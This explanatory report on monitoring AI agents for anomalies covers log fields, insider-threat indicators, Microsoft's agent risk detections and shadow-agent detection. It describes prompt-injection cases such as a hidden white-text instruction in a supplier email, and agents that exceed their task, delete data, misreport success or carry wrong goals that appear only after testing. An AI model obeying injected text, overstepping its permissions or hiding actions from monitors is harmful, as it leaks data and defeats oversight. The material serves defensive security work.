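# Detecting anomalous behaviour in AI agents from data exports, first-time tool use and after-hours activity

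## What can go wrong with an agent, and what an observer can see

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and carries them out through tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, handle purchasing and maintain computers. To do this work, they need accounts, passwords and access to data. An agent that makes a mistake, or that an outsider has manipulated, can do damage using the access it already has, without breaking into anything.

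Anomaly detection means recording what an agent does and picking out activity that looks wrong. Security teams have long watched human staff for signs of trouble such as bulk data exports, first-time use of a system, and work at odd hours. It is an open question whether these signs mean the same thing in an AI agent.

### How an agent acts

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an AI agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. The distinction between the two matters to anyone monitoring an agent, because the model never runs anything itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on the company's Claude models, the model only produces a structured request.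 Ordinary software performs the operation and returns the result to the model, which decides what to do next.

One such request is a tool call. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, a call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, for instance a weather tool and the location "New York". A session is one run of an agent on one assigned task, from start to finish. Here is a short one, invented for illustration, in which a clerk in an accounts department tells an invoice agent to answer a supplier's email:

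1. The model requests the email tool, with the number of the message as the argument. The software fetches the message, in which the supplier asks which of its invoices the firm has paid since July.
2. The model requests the database tool, with a query for payments to that supplier. The software runs the query under the agent's own credentials and returns fourteen rows.
3. The model puts the rows into a spreadsheet and requests the file-sending tool, with the spreadsheet and the supplier's address as arguments. The software sends the file.
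4. The model tells the clerk that it has answered the supplier, and the session ends.

The log of this session can consist of just three tool calls, each with its time, tool, arguments and result. It could also include the clerk's instruction and the text of the email, if someone has arranged to keep them.

The supplier's email is untrusted input, meaning text that an agent reads but that neither its operator nor its user wrote. Web pages and much of what tools return are also untrusted input. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that an agent generally receives its developer's instructions and the material it is working on as a single combined input. Untrusted input is a problem for current agents because nothing reliably marks the instructions as commands and the material as data.

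### Four causes of harm

Suppose instead that the query returns the bank details of all 3,000 suppliers, and the file goes to an address outside the firm. This could have happened in at least four ways.

The agent may have made a mistake or gone beyond its task. Perhaps the supplier asked for "all payments" and the agent took the phrase literally. Anthropic (2026), in its reply to the institute's notice, gives three examples of agents that do harm without being attacked or misused. In one, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, and the agent deletes both sets when the user meant only the overlap. In another, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. The hardest case for a monitor is an agent that has no access to the personnel system but works out salaries from budget documents, offer letters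 and public information, all of which it had permission to read.

Those examples are hypothetical, but the same thing happens in practice. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, highlighted a press report that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not undo the removal.

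An agent whose training has left it with the wrong goals is a more serious problem than one that misreads a single email. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "agentic insider threat" and compares such an agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of what the organisation wants. The survey says that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, which is true by definition because it counts only agents that behave well under test and diverge afterwards. The claim does not establish how common these agents are, but it does give a reason to keep monitoring agents that have passed their tests.

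Prompt injection can also cause this leak. Someone hides instructions in untrusted input to make the agent act for them. For example, the supplier's email might contain an instruction to send the full supplier list to an "auditor", written in white type on a white background so that the clerk doesn't see it. NIST staff built tests of this kind, including one in which the injected text was an instruction to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. Against a model from October 2024, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and attacks the testers designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The model and the percentages are long out of date, but the gap still matters because a real attacker can also tailor an attack to the target.

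The injection and the harm can happen in different sessions. Many agents save notes for later use, and Anthropic points out that an agent may store planted text during routine work and act on it long after any scan of the original document. In a March 2026 letter, Anthropic also wrote that its list of attack routes came from its own research and staged attacks rather than observed incidents. The letter gave firms good reason to prepare for injection, but no figures on how often to expect it.

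Activity recorded under an agent's name may come from someone who has stolen its credentials, the secret keys or tokens it uses to prove its identity to other systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by six cyber agencies from five countries, warns that thieves can take these credentials when an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or protects them badly. The thief can then query the supplier database directly, and the database will record the agent's name.

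Finally, the user may deliberately misuse the agent. The clerk could ask for the full supplier list and have the agent send it to a private address. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate guide, an agent that installs security patches has broad rights to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, which its permissions allow even though the insider does not belong to the group with authority over those logs.

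These causes have rough counterparts among people. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* cites a report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, that attributed 53% of insider events to negligence or error, 20% to compromised or manipulated users, and 27% to malice. So most of the work on human insiders already concerns people who meant no harm. But the percentages describe employees, and there is no reason to expect the same mix from agents.

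### Why the log looks the same

In all four versions of the supplier leak, a plain log contains a large query and an outgoing file, both under the agent's name. Checking permissions does not help, because the agent needs to read the supplier table and send files for its job, so it has the right to do both. A permission check can establish whether an account may perform an action, but not who wanted the action or why.

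The Australian Signals Directorate guide describes a case in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then use it to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

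Official guidance on security incidents has much the same gap. Anthropic observes that all seven example incidents in the institute's incident response handbook begin with "an attacker", and that the handbook's advice on detection concentrates on break-ins and stolen credentials. It was not written for a system that has valid authorisation but pursues the wrong goal.

Narrower permissions would help. If the invoice agent could read only the records of the supplier it was dealing with, none of the four leaks could happen in the form described. The six agencies recommend this kind of restriction, and it should come before any sophisticated monitoring. But it would not prevent harm like that in the salary example, where the agent combined documents it was entitled to open. An agent left with no discretion would also be much less useful to the firm.

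A fuller record would make it easier to tell the causes apart. The email would contain the injected line, the clerk's instruction would reveal misuse, and a stolen key might be used from an unfamiliar network address. This material is often missing. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for detecting abnormal agent behaviour, uses only tool calls and their results, on the grounds that prompts and internal reasoning are often confidential. The agent's closing message is a poor substitute. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes agents that delete data or bypass a control and then report that the task went fine.

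Even a company that keeps the logs may not notice an incident. Another of ITPro's interviewees says that OpenAI had all the logs of the recent incidents involving its agents but still did not catch them. Those incidents include the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face.

In practice, an alert usually has to be based on the activity itself, and an investigator works out the cause afterwards. The right response depends on that cause, since replacing stolen credentials won't stop an agent that is itself misbehaving.

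### Methods inherited from watching people

Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data leaving an organisation and logs the transfer, warns someone or blocks it. It might search outgoing files for account numbers, or for documents labelled "confidential". In the supplier leak, it would inspect the spreadsheet as it was sent. It would have nothing to inspect in the gym case or the deletion of the firewall logs, because the damage happened inside a system and no data left. The Australian Signals Directorate guide recommends DLP "specifically tuned to AI agent behaviours" but gives no tuning instructions.

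User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) starts from the account rather than the data. The software builds a baseline from the past behaviour of each user or system and flags departures from it. According to TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a person's baseline includes login patterns, the systems they open and the data they use. Hunt, in *Bringing agents into the picture*, proposes the same approach for agents: if an agent that normally reads a few documents for a single team starts retrieving far more data from unfamiliar places, someone should investigate, even if it has permission for every step. Both articles are by executives at companies that sell security analytics. They describe the method adequately but are not evidence of how well it works on agents.

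An insider-threat indicator is an observable sign that someone with legitimate access may be misusing it. Standard examples include copying hundreds of files in the week before leaving a job and opening records unrelated to one's work. Each has innocent explanations (people do tidy up their files before they leave), so an indicator is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove misuse on its own. Data loss prevention (DLP) tools or behaviour analytics can detect some indicators, while managers or colleagues report others to the security team.

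### Known patterns and departures from normal

All of these methods detect problems in one or both of two ways. The first is to write down in advance what bad activity looks like and search for matches. A rule for the invoice agent might raise an alert whenever a file with more than a hundred bank account numbers goes to an outside address. Such a rule works from the first day, and the analyst who receives the alert knows exactly why it fired. But rules only catch activity that somebody thought to describe. Liu and colleagues note that writing a comprehensive set of rules takes a lot of manual work and still misses some attacks.

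The alternative is to describe normal activity and flag whatever departs from it. If the invoice agent has never retrieved more than forty rows at once, a query that returns 3,000 stands out, even if nobody foresaw this particular leak. But an unusual query may be harmless, for instance if the agent is preparing the annual accounts for the first time. Harmful activity that looks normal is harder to spot. If an agent has been sending too much data since its first week, its baseline includes the fault, and a thief who uses a stolen key within the agent's usual habits doesn't depart from the baseline at all. The Australian Signals Directorate guide accepts either rules or baselines for monitoring agents. Since they fail in different ways, there is a case for using both.

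### Measuring the errors

Any detector will miss some harmful sessions and raise alerts about some harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of harmful sessions that raise an alert, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that raise one. Precision is the share of alerts that are about harmful sessions, so if one alert in ten concerns a real leak, precision is 10%. Precision is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate because both concern false alarms, but it is a fraction of alerts rather than of harmless sessions.

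The link between them is the base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful. When harmful sessions are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. For the same reason, good results on a test set may not carry over to a working firm. For each of the two settings in their test data, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones, so nearly a fifth were abnormal. A company would not keep using its agents if that share of their sessions were harmful.

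An invented company with illustrative figures helps convert these rates into numbers of alerts. It runs 200 agents, each with 50 sessions and 500 tool calls a day, for a daily total of 10,000 sessions averaging ten tool calls each. If a person needed one minute to read each session's log, reading a day's logs would take about 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

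## Choosing indicators: what carries over from human insiders to agents

Nobody at the example company can read 10,000 session logs a day, so the security team has to decide which signs should trigger an alert. Research on human insiders provides a list to start from. Some signs on it are part of the harmful act, such as copying files to a private account. Others concern the person's circumstances, such as a grudge or a resignation letter. Some of these, such as resignation, cannot apply to an agent, so the team needs to work out which signs carry over before using the list.

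### The CERT scenarios

Much of the research on detecting insiders uses the same invented data. In 2013 the CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute released a set of computer logs from a fictional organisation. They show when employees log on, whom they email, which websites they visit and what they copy to removable drives. Among the ordinary staff, the makers placed a few who do harm. Garchery and Granitzer (2020), in *ADSAGE*, reproduce the five scenarios in version 6.2:

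1. An employee who has never worked after hours or used a removable drive begins logging in after hours, uses a drive and uploads data to WikiLeaks. The employee leaves soon afterwards.
2. An employee browses job sites and approaches a competitor for work. Before leaving, the employee steals data on a thumb drive, using the drive far more than before.
3. A disgruntled system administrator installs a keylogger, which records keystrokes, on his supervisor's machine. The next day he logs in as the supervisor, sends an alarming email to the whole organisation and leaves.
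4. An employee logs into a colleague's machine, searches for interesting files and emails them home, more and more often over three months.
5. A member of a group that has lost many people to layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain.

The WikiLeaks scenario combines activity at an unusual hour, the first use of a tool and an export to an outside site. Four of the five scenarios also include a grievance or a departure.

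Harmful acts make up a tiny share of the recorded activity. *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (Yuan and Wu, 2020) counts 22 malicious actions among the 31,370 by the WikiLeaks uploader, and only four among the 42,438 by the employee who uses Dropbox. For the whole of version 6.2, its tables disagree, giving either 420 or 470 malicious actions out of 135 million, or about three in a million. Malicious activity is much easier to detect in version 4.2 because 70 of the 1,000 employees are malicious. The *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes* acknowledge that this is an unrealistically high amount of malicious data.

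### What invented data can establish

Simulated data avoid two problems with real logs, which expose employees' private activity and may contain harmful acts that nobody has labelled. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer (2013) explain that they chose most of the simulation's settings ad hoc because they had no comparable real data. This limits what tests on the simulation can show. In their example, a test can confirm that a detector finds the 0.1% of users who use removable drives most, but not that those users are more likely to be malicious.

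The same limit applies to after-hours activity. According to the notes for version 4.2, the makers intended after-hours logins to be significant. They gave each simulated employee a steady start time and length of working day, and had only some of them log in after hours. These logins are informative in this data because the makers designed them to be, so a detector's success with them is not evidence about real employees, let alone agents.

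The written content is weaker still. Glasser and Lindauer first generated emails and web pages as loose collections of words drawn from Wikipedia, and later of whole sentences. *Chimera* (2025), which presents a competing dataset, finds that the CERT data have normal activity patterns but meaningless log content. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which presents another, adds that the data lack the chat threads and work tickets of a modern office. Data like these cannot test a detector that examines what an agent read before it acted.

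Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues (2014), in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, partly fixed the problem by inserting scripted malicious activity into the records of real users. But researchers still use the older data, and some forget where it came from. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) uses version 4.2 of it to check whether a method works outside its own simulation, and describes it as "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset". Because version 4.2 is also simulated, the method's drop in false alarms, from about 80 a day to about six, doesn't establish what would happen in a company.

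### Six families of indicator

Signs of unusual access, such as opening records outside one's job, carry over best. An invoice agent that queries the personnel database has departed from its work as plainly as a clerk who does so, and the agent's departure may be easier to spot. Garchery and Granitzer applied a method that predicts the next entry in a machine's log to the CERT employees, and it missed many threats. They suggest that people are less predictable than machines. An agent that handles invoices all day may be more predictable than a person, but the CERT employees were simulated, and a language model can reach the same result through different steps each time.

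Access signs did not reveal every human insider either. Carnegie Mellon University (2006) presented a study of 116 cases in which the typical fraudster used legitimate commands and their own password during working hours. An agent that does harm within its permissions is hard to detect for the same reason.

Data movement also carries over as an indicator, but an agent sends data out through tool calls, such as an email, an upload or a change to a shared document, rather than on a thumb drive. An agent may also retrieve 3,000 records in a few minutes every month to prepare the accounts, which would be surprising from a person.

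After-hours activity means something different for an agent than for a human insider. People keep regular hours because they sleep and go home, and someone who stays late may want an empty office. An agent runs when a schedule, a customer or another program starts it, so activity at three in the morning is suspicious only if nothing should have started the agent then.

Signs of workplace stress are only useful if the insider can feel stress. The CERT simulation gives each employee a hidden level of job satisfaction, and a drop makes the employee less punctual. U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study* opens with a real case, in which a system administrator at a defence manufacturer resented his diminished role. He moved the firm's production software onto a single server and bullied a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. After the firm dismissed him for abusive behaviour,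 a destructive program he had planted ran. His resentment has no counterpart in an agent, which has no career to lose, but an agent could also gather critical software in one place and remove the backups, and a monitor could detect those steps in either case.

A resignation is a useful warning sign for a security team because people often take data when they leave. This indicator does not carry over to agents, since they do not leave to join a competitor. Retiring an agent is an administrative task in which somebody has to cancel its credentials. If an agent's owner has left the firm, the agent may keep running with nobody responsible for it.

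Past violations are harder to carry over from people to agents. *Insider Threat Profile Case Study*, from the security vendor Securonix, cites findings that 80% of sabotage cases involved people with earlier violations or conflicts. A person's history points to a lasting trait or grievance, while an agent's points to its configuration, meaning its model, instructions and tools. If an invoice agent sent a file to the wrong supplier because its instructions were ambiguous, every agent with those instructions has the same fault, even if its record is clean. Once someone corrects the instructions, the old violation is a much weaker indicator.

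| Family | Sign in a person | What it becomes in an agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Opening systems or records outside the job | Same sign, though a new task can explain it | Carries over |
| Data movement | Copying to a thumb drive, emailing files home | Exports through tool calls, often large for good reason | Carries over, through other channels |
| Timing | Logging in after hours | Activity that no schedule or request explains | Changes meaning |
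| Workplace stress | Conflicts, hostile messages | Nothing in the agent; still relevant to the person instructing it | Disappears |
| Resignation | Notice or termination date | Nothing similar; retired or ownerless agents need their access removed | Disappears |
| Past violations | Earlier breach of policy | A fault in a configuration, shared by its copies until corrected | Changes meaning |

### Microsoft's lists for people and for agents

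Microsoft sells monitoring for both people and agents, so its products are a practical test of this sorting. Purview Insider Risk Management scores users' risk based on their activity. Entra ID Protection monitors identities, the accounts that people and agents use to sign in. The table groups both products' main indicators by family, with a dash where the list for agents has no entry.

| Family | Purview, people | Purview, agents | Entra, agents |
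|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Patient records, restricted rooms, risky websites | Sensitive SharePoint files, risky websites | Unfamiliar resources, failed attempts |
| Data movement | Copies to personal storage, sharing with outsiders | Sensitive responses, tools used with sensitive information | – |
| Timing and pace | More activity than usual for that day | – | Spike in sign-ins |
| Workplace stress | Outbursts, bullying, failure to take criticism | – | – |
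| Resignation | Termination date | – | – |
| Past violations | Earlier case that confirmed a violation | – | Administrator's finding of compromise |
| Text given to an AI | Risky prompts to AI tools | Risky prompts to the agent | – |
| Involvement of someone else | Signs that an outsider has the account | – | Sign-in for a risky user, known attack patterns |

Indicators of workplace stress and resignation do not carry over to agents. Microsoft describes five kinds of "Risky Agents" indicator in Purview. They cover the prompts an agent receives, sensitive information in its replies, files in Microsoft's SharePoint document store that the organisation has marked as sensitive or a priority, visits to risky websites, and the use of tools with sensitive information.

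In the supplier leak described earlier, the tool indicator would probably fire when the agent sent 3,000 suppliers' bank details to an outsider. But if the company classes payment records as sensitive, the indicator could also fire when the agent answers one supplier with fourteen rows. To tell the two apart, the team would also have to check how much data the agent sent and to whom.

For people, Purview also has four "boosters" that raise the score of a user who is unusually active that day, has an earlier confirmed violation, belongs to a group the company has given priority, or could do unusual damage. Microsoft judges potential damage partly by access to sensitive content and special permissions, which make sense for an agent, but also by seniority and the number of people who report to the user, which don't. Purview's check on a user's total exports over 30 days has a similar problem,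 because it compares the user with colleagues by job title and place in the hierarchy.

Entra's list for agents has six entries. Microsoft says that the software learns an agent's normal activity, and two of the detections compare the agent with that record:

- Unfamiliar resource access means that the agent has targeted something it doesn't usually use.
- A sign-in spike means that it has signed in more often than usual, perhaps because an attacker is running an automated tool.

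The other four do not depend on the agent's own habits:

- A failed access attempt means that the agent tried to reach something it had no authorisation for, perhaps because a thief was trying out its token.
- Sign-in by a risky user means that the agent acted for a person whose own account is under suspicion.
- Confirmed compromised records an administrator's conclusion, so it adds no new detection.
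- Threat intelligence means that the activity matches attack patterns Microsoft already knows.

None of the six detections depends on the time of day, and all of them run "offline", after the sign-in. They cover sign-ins and access to resources, but not the content of what an agent sends. In the supplier leak, the agent signs in as usual, opens its usual database and uses its usual file-sending tool, so all six may well not fire. The detection for risky users is the most interesting because it makes the human indicators relevant again, applied to the person behind the agent. If a clerk's account is already under suspicion, the invoice agent's work for that clerk deserves a closer look.

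Both products are recent. *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025) announced a public preview of Microsoft's Purview features starting that December. Microsoft automatically turns on a Risky Agents policy for agents on Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, its agent-building platforms, though customers can delete the policy. Documentation from May 2026 still marked the indicators as a preview. *Microsoft Purview for agents* (2026), a notice republished by the IT firm itelio, gave a planned general availability date between mid-June and the end of July for customers with a Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 subscription. In June, Microsoft's *Insider risk management for agents* (2026) still listed the US government version as in development.

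For Entra, Microsoft planned general availability from early July to early August (*New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents*, 2026). A guide by the software vendor AdminDroid, online in August, still showed the report as "Risky Agents (Preview)". It is unclear whether either rollout finished on schedule, so customers should check the status in their administration portal.

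### What is new with agents

An employer rarely knows what an employee was thinking before an export, so it relies on proxies such as a termination date or a hostile message. With an agent, it can read the instructions and documents that preceded the export, if it kept them. A hidden instruction that matches what the agent then did is still only a likely cause, since the match could be a coincidence. Reading this text also intrudes on the privacy of the staff and customers who wrote the prompts and emails. To protect privacy, Purview replaces users' names with pseudonyms by default.

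Many agents are also copies of one another. Suppose 40 of the example company's 200 agents are invoice agents with the same model, instructions and tools. They form a better comparison group than any set of people with the same job title. If one copy sends ten times as many files as the other 39, the cause is unlikely to be a different working style, though it might be more demanding suppliers.

The comparison fails when all 40 change together. If a faulty update made every copy send too much data, none would stand out, so the team also has to compare the whole group with its own past behaviour. It should combine alerts that share a cause, since giving the invoice agents a new tool could otherwise produce 40 first-use alerts in a morning.

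A single compromise can spread in the same way. AdminDroid says that agent identities in Entra have no credentials of their own and sign in through a template called a "blueprint", which several agents can share. Someone who steals a blueprint's credentials may be able to act as any agent built from it. In Microsoft's log of agent risks, one field shows whether a detection concerns an individual agent identity, an agent's user account or a blueprint. An investigator should check this field early, because disabling one agent will not stop a thief who has the blueprint's credentials.

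Prompt injection can spread without any theft. Suppose a planted instruction has a 2% chance of working each time an agent reads it, and each of the 40 invoice agents reads it once. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one agent obeyed would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. But copies tend to respond alike. In the extreme case they all obey or all refuse, so the chance of any leak is 2%, but a leak involves all 40 agents. The expected number of compromised agents is 0.8 either way, but how alike the agents respond determines whether the team should prepare for frequent small incidents or rare large ones. This risk has no close parallel among human clerks, because fooling one does not fool the other 39.

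### Is an agent an insider?

Microsoft treats agents as insiders, writing in its December 2025 announcement that they "operate like human insiders only with machine-speed data processing capabilities". Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* tells administrators to add an agent to a policy "the same way you would include a user". It warns that without that coverage, nothing distinguishes an agent leaking data from one working normally. The argument is persuasive because agents and insiders both do harm with access they already have, and companies already have staff and software for that problem.

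The objection is that many of the older signs work only because of the human motives behind them. An employee copies files because she is leaving, or works late because nobody will see. In the findings that Securonix relays, 84% of saboteurs acted out of revenge. An agent has no such motive, no loyalty to lose and no fear of discovery, so there is no reason to expect the same signs before harm. Glasser and Lindauer wrote that insider threats are "about the actions of humans and not machines" to explain why their simulation had to model human behaviour. They were writing long before companies used agents like these, but the remark applies directly to reusing the indicators for agents.

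Motives still matter, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. A person who injects instructions, steals credentials or misuses an agent has a motive and may well fear discovery. A thief with a stolen key might act in the middle of the night to avoid being noticed. An agent with the wrong goals could also hide its actions without any fear, simply because hiding them helps it reach those goals.

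The analogy with human insiders therefore holds for an agent's access but not for its state of mind. Microsoft's products roughly follow this division, despite the language of the launch announcement. Purview has one policy for people's risky use of AI and another for the agents themselves. In the announcement, published in November 2025, Microsoft promised that indicators designed for agents would "enable precise detection", but this is a vendor's description, not a measured result.

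Losing the human signs also removes a way to reduce false alarms. Purview's policy for departing staff doesn't score anyone until the personnel system reports a termination date. Imagine a firm of 5,000 people in which ten steal data in a year, seven of them among the 250 who resign. Thieves make up 0.2% of the workforce but 2.8% of the leavers. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest staff would produce about 50 false alarms if it watched everyone. If it watched only leavers, it would produce two or three but miss the three thieves who stay.

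Agents don't resign, so the team can't use resignations to narrow down the example company's 10,000 daily sessions. It could instead look for a recent change to an agent's instructions or tools, or for contact with untrusted input. Contact alone wouldn't narrow down the invoice agents' sessions, because every one starts with a supplier's email. For those, the team would need something more specific, such as the agent sending a file to an address that first appeared in the email.

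## Recording what each agent does and establishing what is normal

To raise an alert when an agent sends files to an address that first appeared in a supplier's email, the security team needs records of both the email's text and the files' recipient. If nobody kept the email, no later analysis can recover the link. The team therefore has to decide what to record before it knows which session it will need to investigate.

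### What a log entry needs

The table shows one log entry from the supplier leak, in the version where the email contained a hidden instruction. The agent has just sent the spreadsheet. All the values are invented.

| Field | Example entry | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | invoice-17, with the model, instructions and tools of 21 September | Every baseline, since a new version may behave differently |
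| Person | R. Osei, accounts clerk | Checks for misuse by a person |
| Assigned task | "Tell the supplier which invoices we have paid since July" | Judging whether a step fits the work |
| Session and position | Session 48213, tool call 3 | Unusual orders of tool calls |
| Tool | File sending | First use of a tool |
| Arguments | suppliers.xlsx, to J. Marsh at Northgate Audit | DLP checks on content |
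| Data volume | 3,000 rows, 410 kilobytes | Bulk exports |
| Destination | Northgate Audit, outside the firm | Transfers to new recipients |
| Time and trigger | 5 October 2026, 14:06 UTC, at the clerk's request | After-hours activity |
| Source of each input | File: supplier database. Recipient: supplier's email, untrusted | Transfers that follow outside input |
| Result | Sent | Failed attempts, and the investigation |

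Teams often omit the assigned task from their records. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* explains that a record can show that an agent opened a file, but the assignment helps explain whether it had a reason to. In this case, the task concerns one supplier, but the file covers 3,000 suppliers.

The source of each input is the hardest field to fill in. For example, software can search the session's text for a recipient's address and find it in an email, but this fails if the agent assembled the address from fragments. The log can reliably list what the agent had read before a call, but analysts can only infer which of those texts caused it.

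*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for such entries. It is a draft by one author at a security company, not an internet standard, and it expires in October 2026. Its mandatory fields cover the agent, the machine it runs on, the time and the details of the action. A team that adopted the format would have to add fields for the person, the assigned task and the source of the inputs.

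The draft is more useful on tampering. Each entry carries a running number and a hash of the previous entry. A hash is a short code computed from the entry's text, and it changes if the text is edited. If someone deletes an entry, the numbering has a gap and the hash in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. The chain can't reveal an action that was never recorded, so the software that runs the tools should write the log and keep it where the agent can't access it.

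*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that agent logs commonly include inputs, outputs and timing, but fewer include the agent's permissions or reasoning. Some tools reconstruct missing reasoning from the inputs and outputs, but an investigator should treat the result as a guess, since the agent never produced it.

A firm may not be free to record everything. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security vendor Trellix. Privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring were the most common barrier to detecting insider incidents, at 46%. One compromise is to keep the short fields for months and the full text for a few weeks under restricted access. But the full text may be gone by the time an agent acts on an instruction planted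 in its saved notes.

### Where to record

No single recording point supplies every field.

| Recording point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework, the software that runs the agent | Task, instructions, inputs, tool calls | Agents built on other software, and anyone using a stolen key elsewhere |
| Tool gateway, a checkpoint between agents and tools | Calls, arguments, volumes, destinations | Calls that bypass it, and usually the task |
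| Endpoint, the laptop or server | Programs, commands, connections | Agents in the cloud or inside a virtual machine |
| Network | Addresses, times, volumes | Encrypted content, and the program behind a connection |
| Identity provider, the service that checks sign-ins | Sign-ins and access to resources | What the agent does with the data afterwards |

Wang and colleagues compared logging systems and found that most record inside the framework, where the task and inputs are available. A few record at a gateway or another boundary, which also covers software the firm didn't build. Someone then has to match each call to an agent and a task, though. Only a few systems combine the two approaches. The simplest way to combine them is for the framework to attach the session number to every call.

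Recording at two points also lets the team compare the logs. If the database log contains a query under invoice-17's name at a time when the framework has no session, somebody may be using the agent's key. Of the four possible causes of the supplier leak, this mismatch would point to stolen credentials, without anyone having to read an email. Maintenance scripts that use the same key would produce the same mismatch, which is one more reason to give them their own.

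Network records are the least useful for this purpose. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that a network monitor cannot distinguish an approved application from an unapproved script that calls the same model provider. It also has no record of a model that runs entirely on an employee's laptop.

### Attributing an action to an agent

Companies struggle to establish which agent did something. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* cites a survey commissioned by Aembit in which 68% of organisations could not accurately tell agent activity from human activity. In a Salt Security survey, only 12.5% of respondents said they could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome, and more than six in ten expected to need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what one agent had done the day before. Aembit and Salt Security both sell security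 products, so the figures are best read as rough indications.

Shared accounts are one reason a leak can go unnoticed. Suppose the example company's 40 invoice agents share one database account, and each agent reads 14 rows in each of its 50 daily sessions. Each agent reads 700 rows a day, and the account as a whole reads 28,000. A leak of 3,000 rows is more than four times one agent's daily total, but adds only about 11% to the shared account's. If each agent had its own identity, the leak would be obvious and the company would know which agent to stop.

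When an agent works with a person's delegated permissions, the log should record both the agent's name and the person's. If the invoice agent uses the clerk's permissions and the database records only her name, she may have to explain an export she never requested. She could also blame the agent for an export she did request.

When one agent starts another, the log also needs to show which agent started which. In Sharif's draft, the parent agent signs a record of each agent it starts, and the new agent may not receive wider permissions than its parent has. Revoking the parent's credentials also revokes those of every agent below it. Without these records, the team would have to find the agents one at a time during an incident.

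Some agents exist only for a single job. A security chief quoted by Help Net Security described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team could see the network traffic from such an agent and still struggle to work out which agent sent it. The framework should send each log entry off the machine immediately, because the machine may be gone by the time anyone investigates. Such an agent also doesn't run long enough to build up a history, so its baseline has to be set for the template it was created from.

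### Agents nobody registered

All of this assumes the company knows which agents it has. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems. Monitoring products don't necessarily detect these. Agents do not inherit coverage from broader Purview policies, according to Microsoft, so an administrator has to know about an agent to add it.

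Employees also install or write agents without asking anyone. A working agent can be a few dozen lines of Python, with no installer for a software inventory to detect. The alternative is to identify agents by their behaviour. A program that keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands is probably an agent.

Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell an agent from an ordinary script, because both may do exactly the same things. They call two programs "behavioural twins" if they run the same commands with the same pattern of connections and differ only in identity, meaning the names of the software and of the service it contacts. If an agent *a* and a script *b* have the same behaviour, β(*a*) = β(*b*), then any detector *f* that uses only β must give *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*), so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script.

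Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their argument is true by definition, so the practical question is how often ordinary software comes close to being a twin. They built 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads and ran each five times on one Windows laptop. Three of the workloads were exact twins. One of these ran the same Python script as an agent, with the same command shell, but contacted a public index of Python packages instead of Anthropic. Five other workloads were routine developer tasks, such as installing packages, and the last was a script that had inherited a setting for reaching a company's AI gateway.

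They compared two behaviour-only rules with their own open-source program, Agent Detector. The narrower rule flags an interpreter (a program that runs scripts, such as Python) that has an encrypted web connection and has started a command shell. The broader rule flags any program that meets both conditions. Agent Detector also checks whether the remote service is on a list of 184 entries for AI services, and looks at configuration files and installed software.

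| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Share of flagged programs that were agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Any-program rule | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a package installation. On the same laptop, the broader rule also flagged the code editor and the Windows desktop.

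Even the 69% figure overstates how reliable the interpreter rule would be where agents are less common, because more than half of the programs in the test were agents. If only five in every 100 such programs on a company's laptops were agents, and the rule had the same error rates, it would find about four agents and flag about 42 harmless programs, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

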